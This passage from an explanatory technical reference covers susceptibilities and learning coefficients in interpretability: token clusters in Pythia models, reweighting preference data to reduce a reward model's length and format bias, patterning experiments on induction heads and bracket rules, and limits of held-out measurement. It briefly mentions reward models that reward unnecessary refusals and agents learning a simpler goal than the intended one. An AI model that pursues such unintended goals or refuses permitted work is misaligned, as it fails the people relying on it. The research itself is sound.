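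This produced 510 clusters that Gordon and colleagues consider interpretable. One contains words that begin sentences, such as "Finally" and "Thus". Others contain variable names in mathematical expressions, endings of contractions such as "I'm" and "I've", and commas in lists of email addresses. Related clusters form networks, for example around web page markup and blocks of code.

Clusters that contain only one token are the least surprising, because the network handles the same token in similar ways wherever it occurs. Clusters that join different tokens, such as "True" and "False" or "thus" and "therefore", are more informative. So are cases where one token appears in several clusters, because the susceptibilities must then reflect the context as well as the token. For example, the period has one cluster for decimal points and another for the ends of statements. Opening brackets in multiple-choice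 answers are also separate from those in mathematical functions.

Gordon and colleagues give a simple example of how patterns in the data could produce such splits. In their example, a sentence that has just ended can continue with either a capitalized word or a new line. This distribution has two modes, one for the average of the two continuations and one for the contrast between them. Contexts that nearly always have the same continuation load heavily on the contrast mode, while ambiguous ones do not. If the network has learned to respond to that contrast, the two kinds of context will have different susceptibilities. For real text, this explanation of any given cluster remains a hypothesis, because nobody can compute the full set of modes.

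Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against the features found by another method, sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features respond to a recognizable kind of text. Half of the clusters had a matching feature.

The autoencoders came from Pythia-70M, while the clusters came from a 14-million-parameter model. A match is therefore evidence that the pattern exists in the text and that two models of different sizes respond to it, which fits the idea that clusters reflect modes of the data. It can't show that both methods found the same mechanism in the same network. The 50 percent figure would also be less impressive if arbitrary groups of similar tokens often matched a feature too, which is possible because a large dictionary contains many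 candidates.

The unmatched half of the clusters is harder to interpret. Some may be real patterns that the autoencoders missed, and others may be peculiar to the smaller model or artifacts of the sampling, so a mismatch alone doesn't show which method is better.

Gordon and colleagues also measured the conductance of the token clusters from Pythia-14M in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the clusters remained coherent. Each larger model needed its own susceptibility estimates, so this is good evidence that the clusters are not artifacts of one sampling run or one small network. But because the test only uses clusters found in the small model, it can't detect patterns that only the larger models have learned.

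The clusters are more informative about the data than about the network's circuits. They show that the model responds differently to decimal points than to the ends of statements, but not which heads make the distinction or how. In the small transformer, the link to particular heads came from loadings that researchers could check against ablations. Checking 510 clusters this way takes much more work.

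### A reward model with nine billion parameters

The largest study, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), applies susceptibilities to a reward model, which scores a language model's responses so that further training can favor the better ones. Reward models learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and they often end up favoring long or heavily formatted answers. The study aimed to find which training pairs supported this bias and to reduce it by reweighting them.

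They trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on a public set of preference pairs. To measure the bias, they used RM-Bench, a benchmark with correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response is more elaborate in Easy comparisons, the two styles match in Normal comparisons, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in Hard comparisons. The ordinary reward model was right in 87.6 percent of Easy comparisons but only 42.4 percent of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

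The observables here are the losses on these three groups of comparisons, not the losses of single heads, so the study doesn't show which parts of the network produce the bias. For each of 74,508 training pairs, Wang and colleagues estimated how a slight increase in its weight would change each loss. They then calculated weights intended to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model on the reweighted pairs. They also tried a version with fifteen observables, which treats five subject areas separately.

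| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

These figures are averages over five training runs. With three observables, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the Hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on the Easy ones. Some loss on the Easy comparisons is expected, because a model that ignores style can no longer use it to get them right. The clearest success was in ordinary chat, where accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 percent on the Hard comparisons and stayed at about 74 percent on the Normal ones. For computer code, the reweighting had almost no effect.

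The result is comparable to that of SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model without retraining it. SteerRM improved Hard accuracy by up to 10.3 points in its main configuration and by 13.2 when its developers chose the features using RM-Bench itself, though on different models.

The susceptibilities contained useful information beyond response length. The weights based on them tend to be lower when the preferred response is longer, but the correlation is only −0.23. Wang and colleagues also tried weights based on length alone, at the same overall strength. Those overshot, making the model do better on the Hard comparisons than on the Easy ones, and they reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, much more than the susceptibility-based weights did. These comparisons don't show whether an influence function that takes less compute would have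 picked out much the same pairs.

The best evidence that individual weights are meaningful comes from a failure with three observables. Accuracy fell by 44.1 points on Easy comparisons where the model should prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues suspected that the drop came from training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favor of a response at least twice as long. The 2,112 pairs of this kind had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs.

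They set the weights of those pairs back to 1 and retrained. The drop shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, while the improvement on the Hard comparisons grew slightly, from 14.2 to 14.6 points. So fewer than 3 percent of the training pairs accounted for most of the damage. Here they used susceptibilities to identify particular data, then changed those data and measured the effect, a kind of test that the work on attention heads mostly lacks.

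With fifteen observables, the problem with refusals almost disappeared without manual correction, but the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Neither benchmark is therefore a fully independent test, and the gains might be smaller on other data.

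The weights from the 9-billion-parameter model also improved accuracy in models for which nobody had computed susceptibilities. With three observables, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. In Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The weights thus reflect something about the preference data, but they seem to be more useful when the two models are similar.

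The theory does not fully explain this success, because a susceptibility predicts the response to a very small change in the data and these changes were large. The weights were even negative for 5.3 percent of pairs with three observables and 18.1 percent with fifteen, and Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs. They regard susceptibilities as a guide to the direction of the change, and treat the usefulness of that guide for such large changes as an experimental finding.

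Nobody has established how well the samples from the reward model represent its localized posterior, and Ji and colleagues found that standard sampling settings moved the weights of a billion-parameter model far enough to change its predictions. This uncertainty matters less for this study than it would for a claim about the geometry around the trained weights, because retraining tested the result directly. The estimates took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, not counting any retraining.

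## Reweighting the data to change which solution is learned

The weights that reduced the reward model's bias came from a method called patterning, which Wang and Murfet first tried on networks small enough to retrain many times. Patterning starts with a desired change in a network's internal structure and calculates which change in the training data should produce it, whereas interpretability research usually tries to work out the structure of a network that is already trained. Patterning also tests whether susceptibilities connect data to structure, because if they do, changing the data should change the structure in the predicted direction.

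### Inverting the response matrix

Let dμ be a list of small changes in the posterior averages of the observables, and let dh be a list of small changes in the weights of the training examples. Arrange the response matrix χ with a row for each observable and a column for each example. Up to a constant factor,

dμ = χ · dh

Patterning fixes the left-hand side at a target and solves for dh. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different reweightings would reach the same target. Wang and Murfet choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, which they get from the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse χ⁺:

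dh = χ⁺ · dμ_target

A singular value decomposition splits χ into pairs, each consisting of a pattern v in the data and a pattern u in the observables, coupled with strength σ. Reweighting the data along v by some amount moves the observables along u by σ times that amount. Moving the observables along u by a given amount therefore requires reweighting along v by that amount divided by σ, which is large when the coupling is weak.

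Suppose two heads respond to two kinds of token as follows:

| | Tokens of kind A | Tokens of kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Head 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

Raising both weights by about 0.053 raises both averages by 0.1. To raise the average for head 1 by 0.1 and lower the one for head 2 by 0.1, we have to raise the weight of A by 1 and lower that of B by 1, a change 19 times as large. If all four entries were 1, every reweighting would move both averages equally, so the pseudoinverse would return no change when asked to move them in opposite directions. When a target is only partly reachable, the pseudoinverse returns the smallest of the reweightings that come closest to it.

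Weak coupling also magnifies measurement errors. If the true value of the two smaller entries were 0.95 instead of 0.9, separating the heads would take changes of 2 instead of 1. Wang and colleagues mention this problem in their reward-model study. They also mention a standard remedy, which is to limit how much the inverse can amplify weak patterns, but they did not try it.

The small two-layer transformer, whose heads mostly respond alike, has this kind of response matrix. The first principal component of its susceptibilities explains 95.75 percent of the variance, and the second, which is associated with the induction circuit, explains 2.24 percent. Each component's share is proportional to the square of its strength, so a change along the second component needs about 6.5 times as much reweighting as an equal change along the first. An equal change along the fifth needs about 20 times as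 much.

The equation describes how the localized posterior around a finished network would shift. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) distinguishes this from what a network does when training continues. Wang and Murfet go further and use susceptibilities from finished networks to choose data for new networks trained from scratch. The theory doesn't guarantee that this works, so the case for patterning depends on the retraining results.

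### Preventing and speeding up induction heads

The first experiment targeted the pattern of head responses in the second component. When the target is a single pattern u, the equation gives a reweighting along the matching data pattern v. Tokens that complete a repeated sequence have strongly negative scores on this component, so giving them more weight should promote the induction circuit and giving them less should suppress it.

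Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities for enough text to fill about 4,000 training steps. In the training loss, they gave every token with a score below −2 a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. They kept the weight at 1 for scores above 0 and interpolated for scores in between. A token with weight 0 stays in the text as context, but the network isn't trained to predict it. For each setting, they trained four networks for up to about 20,000 steps, repeating the same text several times.

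To detect induction heads, they used the prefix-matching score. When a token recurs, this score measures how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. (The paper presents the scores as plots.)

| Weight on induction tokens | Effect on induction heads | Variance in second component, one network each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost entirely prevented | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one head, sometimes two | 2.96% |
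| 2 | Earlier formation and higher scores | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier formation and higher scores, often three heads | 2.16% |

Previous-token heads, the other half of the circuit, followed a similar pattern. At weight 0, the average susceptibility to induction patterns was also about a tenth of its normal size. The second component's share of the variance fell when the circuit was missing but did not rise when the circuit was stronger, so this share can't measure the circuit's strength.

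This is causal evidence that the tokens identified by the second component help build the circuit, which the measurements on the finished network did not provide. The direction of the effect is not surprising, because a network that isn't trained to predict repeated sequences is unlikely to learn to copy them. Searching the text for repeated pairs could also find many of these tokens. Wang and Murfet do not compare their weights with such a rule, so we can't tell how much the susceptibilities added.

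Removing the induction tokens also somewhat changed the responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening delimiters. On the original text, the network trained with the ordinary data weighting had the lowest loss, and the one trained with induction tokens at weight 0 had the highest. Computing the susceptibilities for this experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes (runs of the network on a sample), roughly 500 times the compute needed to train the network once.

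### Removing one fin and growing another

Two simpler checks did not use the equation. The spacing fin is the part of the token map made up of long runs of spaces, so Wang and Murfet removed those runs from the data. They replaced each run of spaces with a single space, and each run of spaces and line breaks with a single line break, then retrained the network.

When the new network was measured on the original text, the tokens from the fin had moved toward the tail of the map and spread out, losing their orderly arrangement. Its loss was slightly worse than the original network's on ordinary text, but almost the same on text without long runs of spaces. The damage therefore seems mostly limited to the removed pattern, although responses to numbers also changed.

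The reverse test attempted to create a similar fin for delimiters. Half of the closing curly brackets in the training text were replaced with runs of random length, up to 50 brackets long. The map of the retrained network had a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding delimiters, and the network's loss on ordinary text was nearly the same as before.

Removing the spacing fin is the more convincing result because both maps used the original text and only the network's training differed. The map with the delimiter fin used the modified text, which contains many more long runs of brackets, so some of the new shape might have appeared even with the original network. Measuring the original network on the modified text would test this, but the published maps do not include that comparison.

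### Which strings favor which bracket rule

Wang and Murfet tested whether reweighting the data can change which of two solutions a network learns, which is harder than speeding up a circuit that would have formed anyway. They used the bracket task of Li and colleagues, in which the Nested and Equal-Count rules agree on every training string but disagree on the excluded ones, such as `)(`. Off-distribution accuracy is the share of excluded strings that a network rejects, as it should under the Nested rule, so it is 1 for a perfect Nested network and 0 for a perfect Equal-Count network.

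If both solutions have zero training loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower LLC. The goal is therefore to lower the LLC of the Nested solution and raise that of the Equal-Count solution. The two observables are the average excess losses of the whole network near each solution, which are proportional to the usual LLC estimates. So χ has two rows, χᴺ measured at the Nested solution and χᴱ measured at the Equal-Count solution.

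Let a be the sum of the squares of the entries in χᴺ, c the same sum for χᴱ, and b the sum of the products of matching entries. For a target of −ε at Nested and +ε at Equal-Count, the pseudoinverse gives

dh = ε / (ac − b²) · [ (a + b)·χᴱ − (b + c)·χᴺ ]

Wang and Murfet simplify this by assuming that b = 0 and a = c. The second assumption is enough. When a = c, the factor a + b cancels and the result is

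dh = ε / (a − b) · (χᴱ − χᴺ)

Each string's change in weight is therefore proportional to its susceptibility gap, χᴱ − χᴺ. The more alike the two rows are, the closer b is to a and the larger the reweighting has to be. Here is an example with three strings, where a = c = 26 and b = 22:

| String | χᴺ | χᴱ | Change in weight when ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

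String 3 has the largest effect on each solution, but it affects both equally, so its weight doesn't change.

To estimate the gaps, Wang and Murfet took 30 of the two- and three-layer networks that Li and colleagues had trained and measured each network's susceptibility to each of 1,024 training strings. They used the average over the three networks with the highest off-distribution accuracy (0.911 to 0.915) as an estimate of χᴺ, and the average over the three with the lowest (0.000, 0.001 and 0.111) as an estimate of χᴱ.

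The strings with the most extreme gaps suggested two types:

- An "almost nested" string is a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing parentheses, such as `(())))`. These strings had relatively high susceptibilities in the Nested networks.
- An "almost equal" string has two more parentheses of one kind than of the other. As one reads it from left to right, closing parentheses also outnumber opening ones at least as often as the reverse. An example is `)())`. These strings had relatively high susceptibilities in the Equal-Count networks.

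Both rules reject both types. For "almost equal", the most extreme examples were strings that both rules accept, but Wang and Murfet could not see what these had in common, so they used the rejected strings, which were nearly as extreme.

They then generated new strings of each type instead of applying the calculated weights to the existing ones. The experiment therefore tests whether susceptibility gaps can be used to identify useful data, not whether the equation gives the right weight for each string.

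"Almost nested" strings are plausibly hard for a Nested network because closing parentheses outnumber opening ones only at the last two positions, so a network that looks for such violations has little evidence for rejecting them. "Almost equal" strings often have many violations, but they are plausibly hard for an Equal-Count network because their total count is off by only two. Someone who knew both rules might have thought of similar strings without measuring any susceptibilities.

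### Retraining on the new datasets

The original training set had 100,000 strings that both rules accept and 100,000 that both reject. For the "almost nested" dataset, Wang and Murfet removed 36,600 rejected strings and added two copies each of 18,300 new ones. For the "almost equal" dataset, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of 19,000 new ones. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten random starting points and ten orderings of the data.

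They also computed LLCs on all three datasets for 15 three-layer networks that Li and colleagues had trained on the original data. They plot the values, and in the text they describe only the changes from the original dataset:

| Dataset | LLC of Equal-Count networks | LLC of Nested networks | Mean off-distribution accuracy of 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
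| With "almost nested" strings | Hardly changed | Much higher | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | Lower | Much lower | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With the "almost equal" strings, more networks learned Nested than before, but many did not. Some networks have intermediate accuracies, so the mean accuracy of 0.497 doesn't imply that exactly half the networks follow each rule.

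Wang and Murfet suggest that the "almost nested" strings had the larger effect because they are rarer. Among 100,000 randomly generated strings, about 500 were "almost nested" and about 3,700 were "almost equal". If the original rejected strings had similar proportions, the new datasets increased the number of "almost nested" strings about 70-fold and the number of "almost equal" strings about 20-fold.

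The results don't establish that the LLC on the original dataset separates the two kinds of network. Wang and Murfet don't claim that it does, and they base their conclusions on how the coefficients change. Most networks trained on the original data learned Equal-Count. If training selected solutions as the Bayesian posterior does, this would be consistent with Equal-Count having a lower LLC. But Li and colleagues found that the preferred rule also depends on the network and the training settings. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favored Equal-Count in three-layer networks and Nested in two-layer ones.

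For both modified datasets, the relative change in the LLCs matched the direction in which retraining moved the networks. This agrees with the Bayesian account, but two shifts are not much evidence for it. A simpler mechanism could also explain the results. If a dataset contains many strings that are hard to classify by one rule, gradient descent may make faster progress on the other rule, regardless of the geometry near the finished solutions.

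The LLC measurements also weren't fully independent of the choice of strings, because the 15 networks include five of the six that Wang and Murfet used to choose the string types. The retraining experiments used only new networks, so their results are stronger evidence.

### The prediction that failed

The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the Equal-Count solutions. Instead, the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell more for Nested. The relative change still favored Nested, so retraining went in the intended direction, but for a reason Wang and Murfet had not predicted.

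They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. It was certainly large, since the new strings made up about 18 percent of the "almost nested" dataset and more than a third of the "almost equal" one. With their setting of nβ = 100 and new strings making up one third of the data, the approximation would hold only if the loss difference typically varied by well below 0.03.

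Another possible explanation applies even to very small changes. Wang and Murfet checked their prediction with an LLC computed from the loss on the new data, but the susceptibility tracks only the original loss, so the two can move in opposite directions.

In an example with a single weight, the loss has curvature 1 on the original data and 0.5 on the added strings, with nβ = 100 and γ = 500 as in the bracket experiment. Adding the strings lets the weight vary more, so the average original loss rises and the susceptibility is positive. This contributes about +0.007 to the LLC estimate per unit of h, the share of new data. But the loss on the combined data is also flatter, which contributes about −0.042, so the LLC estimate falls at a rate of about 0.035 per unit of h.

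A high susceptibility can therefore mean either that a string is hard for a solution or that it constrains the weights less than the average string does. In the second case, adding many such strings could lower the LLC. This might be what happened with the "almost equal" strings, although nobody has tested it. It can't explain every case, because the "almost nested" strings had high susceptibilities at the Nested solutions and raised the LLC there. In a network with many weights, new data can constrain the weights less in some directions and more in others, so the susceptibility and the LLC can rise together.

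Including the change in the loss itself would correct the prediction and should require little extra computation, because the same samples can be used.

### What the choice of strings required

Both rules give every added string the same label, so the new datasets contained no direct evidence about how to label a string such as `)(`. They still changed the outcome of most of the Nested-leaning training runs. Data that two solutions handle equally well can therefore strongly influence which one a network learns, and so how it behaves on inputs outside the training distribution.

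But Wang and Murfet needed the excluded strings to choose the new data. They sorted the 30 networks by accuracy on those strings, and without this sorting they would not have known which susceptibilities belonged to which rule. The measurements on training strings did not reveal the off-distribution behavior, but they showed how to influence it once Wang and Murfet had identified it.

Anyone who has the excluded strings and their correct labels could also add them to the training set, so that the two rules disagree on the training data. Patterning would be more useful when there are too few examples of the behavior to train on but enough to sort some trained networks. The bracket experiment did not test how few examples would suffice.

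It may be possible to sort the networks without the excluded strings. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones on strings like those in training. Networks with such heads were more likely to follow Nested on the excluded strings. Wang and Murfet could in principle have used these heads to form their two groups, but they would have misplaced some networks. Li and colleagues also knew both rules in advance, so they knew what kind of attention pattern to look for.

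With an unfamiliar task, researchers may not know the possible rules. Even in the bracket task, Li and colleagues found a third group of networks that judged excluded strings by their first symbol alone. These networks could not have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it wrongly accepts half the strings that should be rejected. All of them had one layer and were trained without weight decay, so they were not among the 30 that Wang and Murfet used. Someone who sorted networks into only two groups could easily miss a rule like this.

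Wang and Murfet suggest that patterning could eventually make agents less likely to learn a simpler goal than the intended one. To choose the data, researchers would still need examples of this unwanted solution or another way to recognize it. The reward-model study had a similar requirement, since its target came from a benchmark that already measured the bias.

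## What measuring on held-out data can and cannot reveal

In the bracket and reward-model experiments, researchers already had a test for the unwanted behavior. Often they have only some inputs like those a model will receive in use, and no reliable way to judge its answers. They could still compute learning coefficients and susceptibilities on those inputs, hoping to learn something that the training data don't show.

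### From structure to generalization

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that networks can fit the training data equally well but generalize differently, because their internal algorithms and representations differ. They conclude that researchers have to study this structure as well as the training loss.

This is an argument for studying structure in general. To justify measuring on held-out data, we also have to assume that the loss landscape on new inputs carries usable information about the structure beyond what the network's outputs on those inputs show.

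Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that ordinary testing may not be enough for advanced AI, which may push the world far outside the conditions of its training. They compare this to steam engines, which engineers first built by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics once the engines ran at extreme pressures and temperatures. This argument supports measuring on training data better than measuring on held-out data, because without examples of the extreme conditions, nobody can compute a coefficient on them. Held-out measurement is most likely to help when researchers have the inputs but can't label them.

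They also worry that safety training may create shallow structures, which a change in the data could disrupt more easily than a model's capabilities. Part of their evidence is that further fine-tuning can easily undo safety training. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so this is only indirect evidence about deployment, where the inputs change and the weights stay fixed.

### A model with two weights

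We can test the idea on a model small enough to solve exactly. (The example and its arithmetic are this reference's own.) The model receives two numbers and predicts

a·x₁ + b·x₂

The correct output has the same form, plus random noise of variance 1. The loss is then half the squared error, up to a constant. In training, x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and x₂ is always 0. In deployment, x₁ and x₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

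Suppose training has found the correct a, and let u and v be the displacements of a and b from their trained values. The excess training loss is ½u², which doesn't depend on b, so the training coefficient is 1/2 for every value of b. The gradient of the training loss with respect to b is also zero, so b keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it toward 0. Solutions with the same training geometry can therefore give different outputs on new inputs, as in the first section's example.

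The estimates below use nβ = 100 and γ = 1 unless stated otherwise. With these settings, the closed form for a quadratic loss gives a training estimate of 0.495.

### The choice of labels

The self-labeled loss requires only the deployment inputs. Here it is ½u² + ½v², so the coefficient is 1 and the estimate is 0.990. Comparing this with the training estimate of 0.495 shows that the model's output on the deployment inputs depends on another weight, which training did not constrain.

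The coefficient is the same for every b, so it doesn't show what the model does with x₂. Running the model once on the input (0, 1) does, because the output is b. The coefficient adds only that the training data did not determine this output, which could be a useful warning when nobody can judge whether the output is right. Retraining from several random starting points and comparing the outputs would give the same warning more directly, but for a large model it would take far more compute.

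Now suppose researchers have correct labels and the correct b is 1. The excess deployment loss is then ½u² + ½(b − 1)², and the trained weights minimize it only if the trained b is also 1.

| Trained b | Excess loss in deployment | Estimate with the model's own labels | Estimate with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.990 | 0.490 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.990 | −49.0 |

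In the last row, the sampler starts with an excess loss of 0.5 and moves b to about 0.99, where the excess is almost gone. The average loss is therefore about 0.49 below the starting loss, and multiplying by 100 gives −49. A learning coefficient can't be negative, so anyone who gets this result can tell that the estimate is wrong.

The middle row is more dangerous because it could lead a researcher to conclude that the deployment inputs don't use b. The error in b is small, but its effect on the estimate almost exactly cancels the contribution of one weight, so the result is 0.490, nearly the same as the training estimate.

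With correct labels, the estimate is close to 0.99 minus 100 times the excess loss. It therefore reflects the error through the excess loss, which an ordinary test on the same labeled data would measure directly.

Hoogland and colleagues saw the same kind of failure during training, when weak localization let their chains move to weights with lower loss. Stronger localization gave them stable estimates, even for networks that had probably not reached a minimum. In the example, however, no localization strength γ makes the estimate for a trained b of 0 positive. At γ = 10,000 it is still about −0.98.

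They also speculate that, away from a minimum, the estimator may effectively measure the coefficient of some other function that has a critical point at the current weights. The self-labeled loss is an explicit example of such a function. The current weights minimize it, but it does not use the correct answers.

### Sampling on one distribution and scoring on another

Researchers could instead draw the samples using the training loss, for which the weights are at a minimum, and then evaluate the deployment loss at the sampled weights. In the example, the training data hold u to a variance of 1/101, but only the spring restrains v, whose variance is 1/γ. The scaled average rise in deployment loss is

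nβ · ½ · (1/101 + 1) ≈ 50.5

Raising the localization strength γ to 10 changes the variances to 1/110 and 1/10, and the result falls to 5.45. The model and the data haven't changed, so this number, which γ largely determines, can't be a learning coefficient.

Still, the dependence on γ could be useful. The tenfold increase cuts the contribution of b from 50 to 5, but cuts the contribution of a only from 0.495 to 0.455. A result nearly inversely proportional to γ therefore suggests that deployment depends on directions that training hardly constrains.

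The score is the same with correct labels as with the model's own, and it is the same for every trained value of b, so it can't be used to tell whether b is right. The spring lets b move up or down equally easily, so any improvement from moving toward the correct value cancels the harm from moving away. This also avoids the negative estimates.

### Mixing in some deployment data

Now suppose a share h of the data comes from deployment and the rest from training. With the model's own labels, the loss has a curvature of 1 in a and h in b. The exact coefficient is 1/2 when h is 0 and 1 for any positive h, but the estimates rise gradually as h increases. The last column gives the estimate with correct labels when the trained b is 0 and the correct b is 1.

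| Deployment share h | Exact coefficient, own labels | Estimate, own labels | Estimate, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.745 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.950 | −4.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.990 | −49.0 |

The estimate depends on how common the new inputs are, as with the rare inputs discussed earlier. A researcher could move the estimate anywhere between 0.495 and nearly 1 by changing h, nβ or γ, without changing the model.

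With correct labels, adding 1 percent of deployment data lowers the estimate from 0.495 to 0.370. The new data constrain a weight, but the lower estimate makes it look as if they freed one. Unlike −49, 0.370 is a plausible value.

When the model labels the data itself, measuring on a mixture can reveal more than measuring on deployment data alone. Two datasets can have the same coefficient while constraining different weights, as the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) did in the first section's network, and only a mixture shows the difference. Adding self-labeled data can't lower the exact coefficient, so if it rises, the new inputs constrain the weights in new ways.

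### Why the usual susceptibility is zero

With the usual observable for the whole model, a susceptibility does not detect the new constraint, even though it measures the response to a small h. The observable is the excess training loss, ½u². The difference between the deployment loss and the training loss depends only on b. Under the training posterior a and b vary independently, so the covariance between the observable and this difference is zero, both with the model's own labels and with correct ones.

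This result conflicts with a common interpretation of susceptibilities. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes them as agreeing to leading order with the rate at which the refined LLC changes, and interprets a positive value as an increase in effective complexity and a negative value as a decrease. In the example, the susceptibility is exactly zero, but the self-labeled LLC estimate initially rises at a rate of 50 per unit of h.

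The whole rise comes from the change in the loss being averaged, a term that the susceptibility leaves out. This term is 50, which is 100 times the average of ½v². It is also the difference between the 50.5 from scoring the training samples on deployment data and the training estimate of 0.495. Researchers could therefore recover the term from samples they already have, but its size would again depend on γ.

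The posterior does respond to correctly labeled deployment data. If the trained b is 0, adding 1 percent of such data moves b's posterior average halfway to the correct value of 1. This shift doesn't show up in the excess training loss, which doesn't depend on b.

Elliott and colleagues note that susceptibilities can use other observables, such as a model's activations or the probabilities of its actions. Here a natural choice is the output on (0, 1), which is b. With correct labels, its susceptibility is

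χ = (1 − trained b) / γ

This is positive when b is too low, negative when b is too high and zero when b is correct, so its sign gives the direction in which b should change. With the model's own labels it is always zero, because those labels don't shift the average. A susceptibility can therefore point toward the correct behavior on new inputs, but only if the observable depends on that behavior and the labels contain the correct answer.

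### Which results need the linear model

The coefficient is the same for every b only because the model is so simple. If the model predicted a·x₁ + b²·x₂ instead, the self-labeled loss would grow as the fourth power of b around b = 0, and the deployment coefficient would be 3/4 there, compared with 1 at b = 1. The coefficient would then distinguish a solution that ignores x₂ from one that uses it, but it would still be the same at b = 1 and b = 2. A lower value would not mean better behavior, since ignoring x₂ may be right or wrong.

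The example is also an unusually hard case for measurements on training data, because every value of b gives exactly the same training landscape. In the bracket task, by contrast, the same change in the data shifted the two rules' LLCs by different amounts.

The exact zero for the susceptibility is also a special case, because it requires the training loss and the difference between the two losses to depend on separate, independent weights. In a neural network, the same weights usually affect both. But even a nonzero susceptibility may contain no information about the free weights. If x₁ had variance 2 in deployment, the susceptibility in the example would be slightly negative because of a alone, and it would be the same for every b.

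No measurement made only from a trained model, its training data and unlabeled deployment inputs can show whether the model follows the intended rule. Two worlds could share all three but differ in which answers are correct, and the measurement would give the same result in both. It may still reveal how the model computes its answers, and with enough skill even which rule it follows. People who know what they want the model to do have to judge whether that rule is the intended one.

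The problem with correct labels also arises here, because when a model makes systematic errors in deployment, nearby weights often do better. The size of the distortion depends on the model and the sampler, so the value −49 is specific to this example.

If weights are sampled using the training loss and scored on the deployment loss, the result depends on the localization strength γ whenever the deployment loss changes along directions that leave the training loss unchanged. In a neural network, the result may not be proportional to 1/γ, because the loss may not stay quadratic as the weights move farther from where sampling started.

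In practice, the self-labeled coefficient is the most defensible held-out measurement. Measuring on chosen data can be informative about single components, as Wang and colleagues found with the two induction heads. For a whole model, a higher coefficient on new inputs would need a baseline, because a large network may use some weakly constrained directions on almost any dataset. It could be compared with the coefficient on a fresh sample of data like the training data, measured with the same settings.

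### A coefficient that fell as robustness declined

Two studies of transformers trained on linear regression show how the training LLC relates to off-distribution performance. In both, each sequence contains pairs of inputs x and outputs y that follow a hidden linear rule, with some noise. The network has to infer the rule from earlier pairs and predict y for the next x. Researchers know the correct answers on unusual sequences, so they can measure directly how well a network does on them.

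Hoogland and colleagues trained a network with about 50,000 weights, drawing a new random rule for every sequence. They used the LLC to divide training into stages, as they had with their language model.

| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts roughly zero, ignoring the earlier pairs |
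| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to infer the rule from the pairs |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Remains less robust to large inputs |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

During LR3 and LR4, the LLC fell by 56.4 in total and the test loss kept improving slightly, but the network became worse at sequences whose inputs were much larger than usual (a scale parameter above about 3, compared with 1 in training). This happened mainly between steps 75,000 and 130,000. Someone who saw only the LLC and test loss curves might think that the network had found a simpler and better solution.

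Over the same period, performance kept improving on sequences where the hidden rule was unusually large, rather than the inputs. So during a single fall in the LLC, performance changed in opposite directions on two kinds of unusual data.

The relation was no simpler while the LLC was rising. Early in LR2, the network's predictions on unusual sequences shrank rapidly toward zero. Between steps 4,000 and 23,000, they recovered for moderately large inputs but not for the most extreme ones.

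Hoogland and colleagues partially explain the falling LLC. A layer normalization step rescales the network's internal vectors and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. During LR3 and LR4, many of these weights went to zero in the final normalization step, so later weights applied to those coordinates had little or no effect on the output, which would lower the LLC. The normalization weights went to zero at the same time as the network lost robustness, but Hoogland and colleagues don't show that this caused the loss.

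Large inputs are extremely rare in the training distribution but not absent, so an estimate at ordinary settings could almost entirely miss the constraints they impose.

### Networks that generalized first and memorized later

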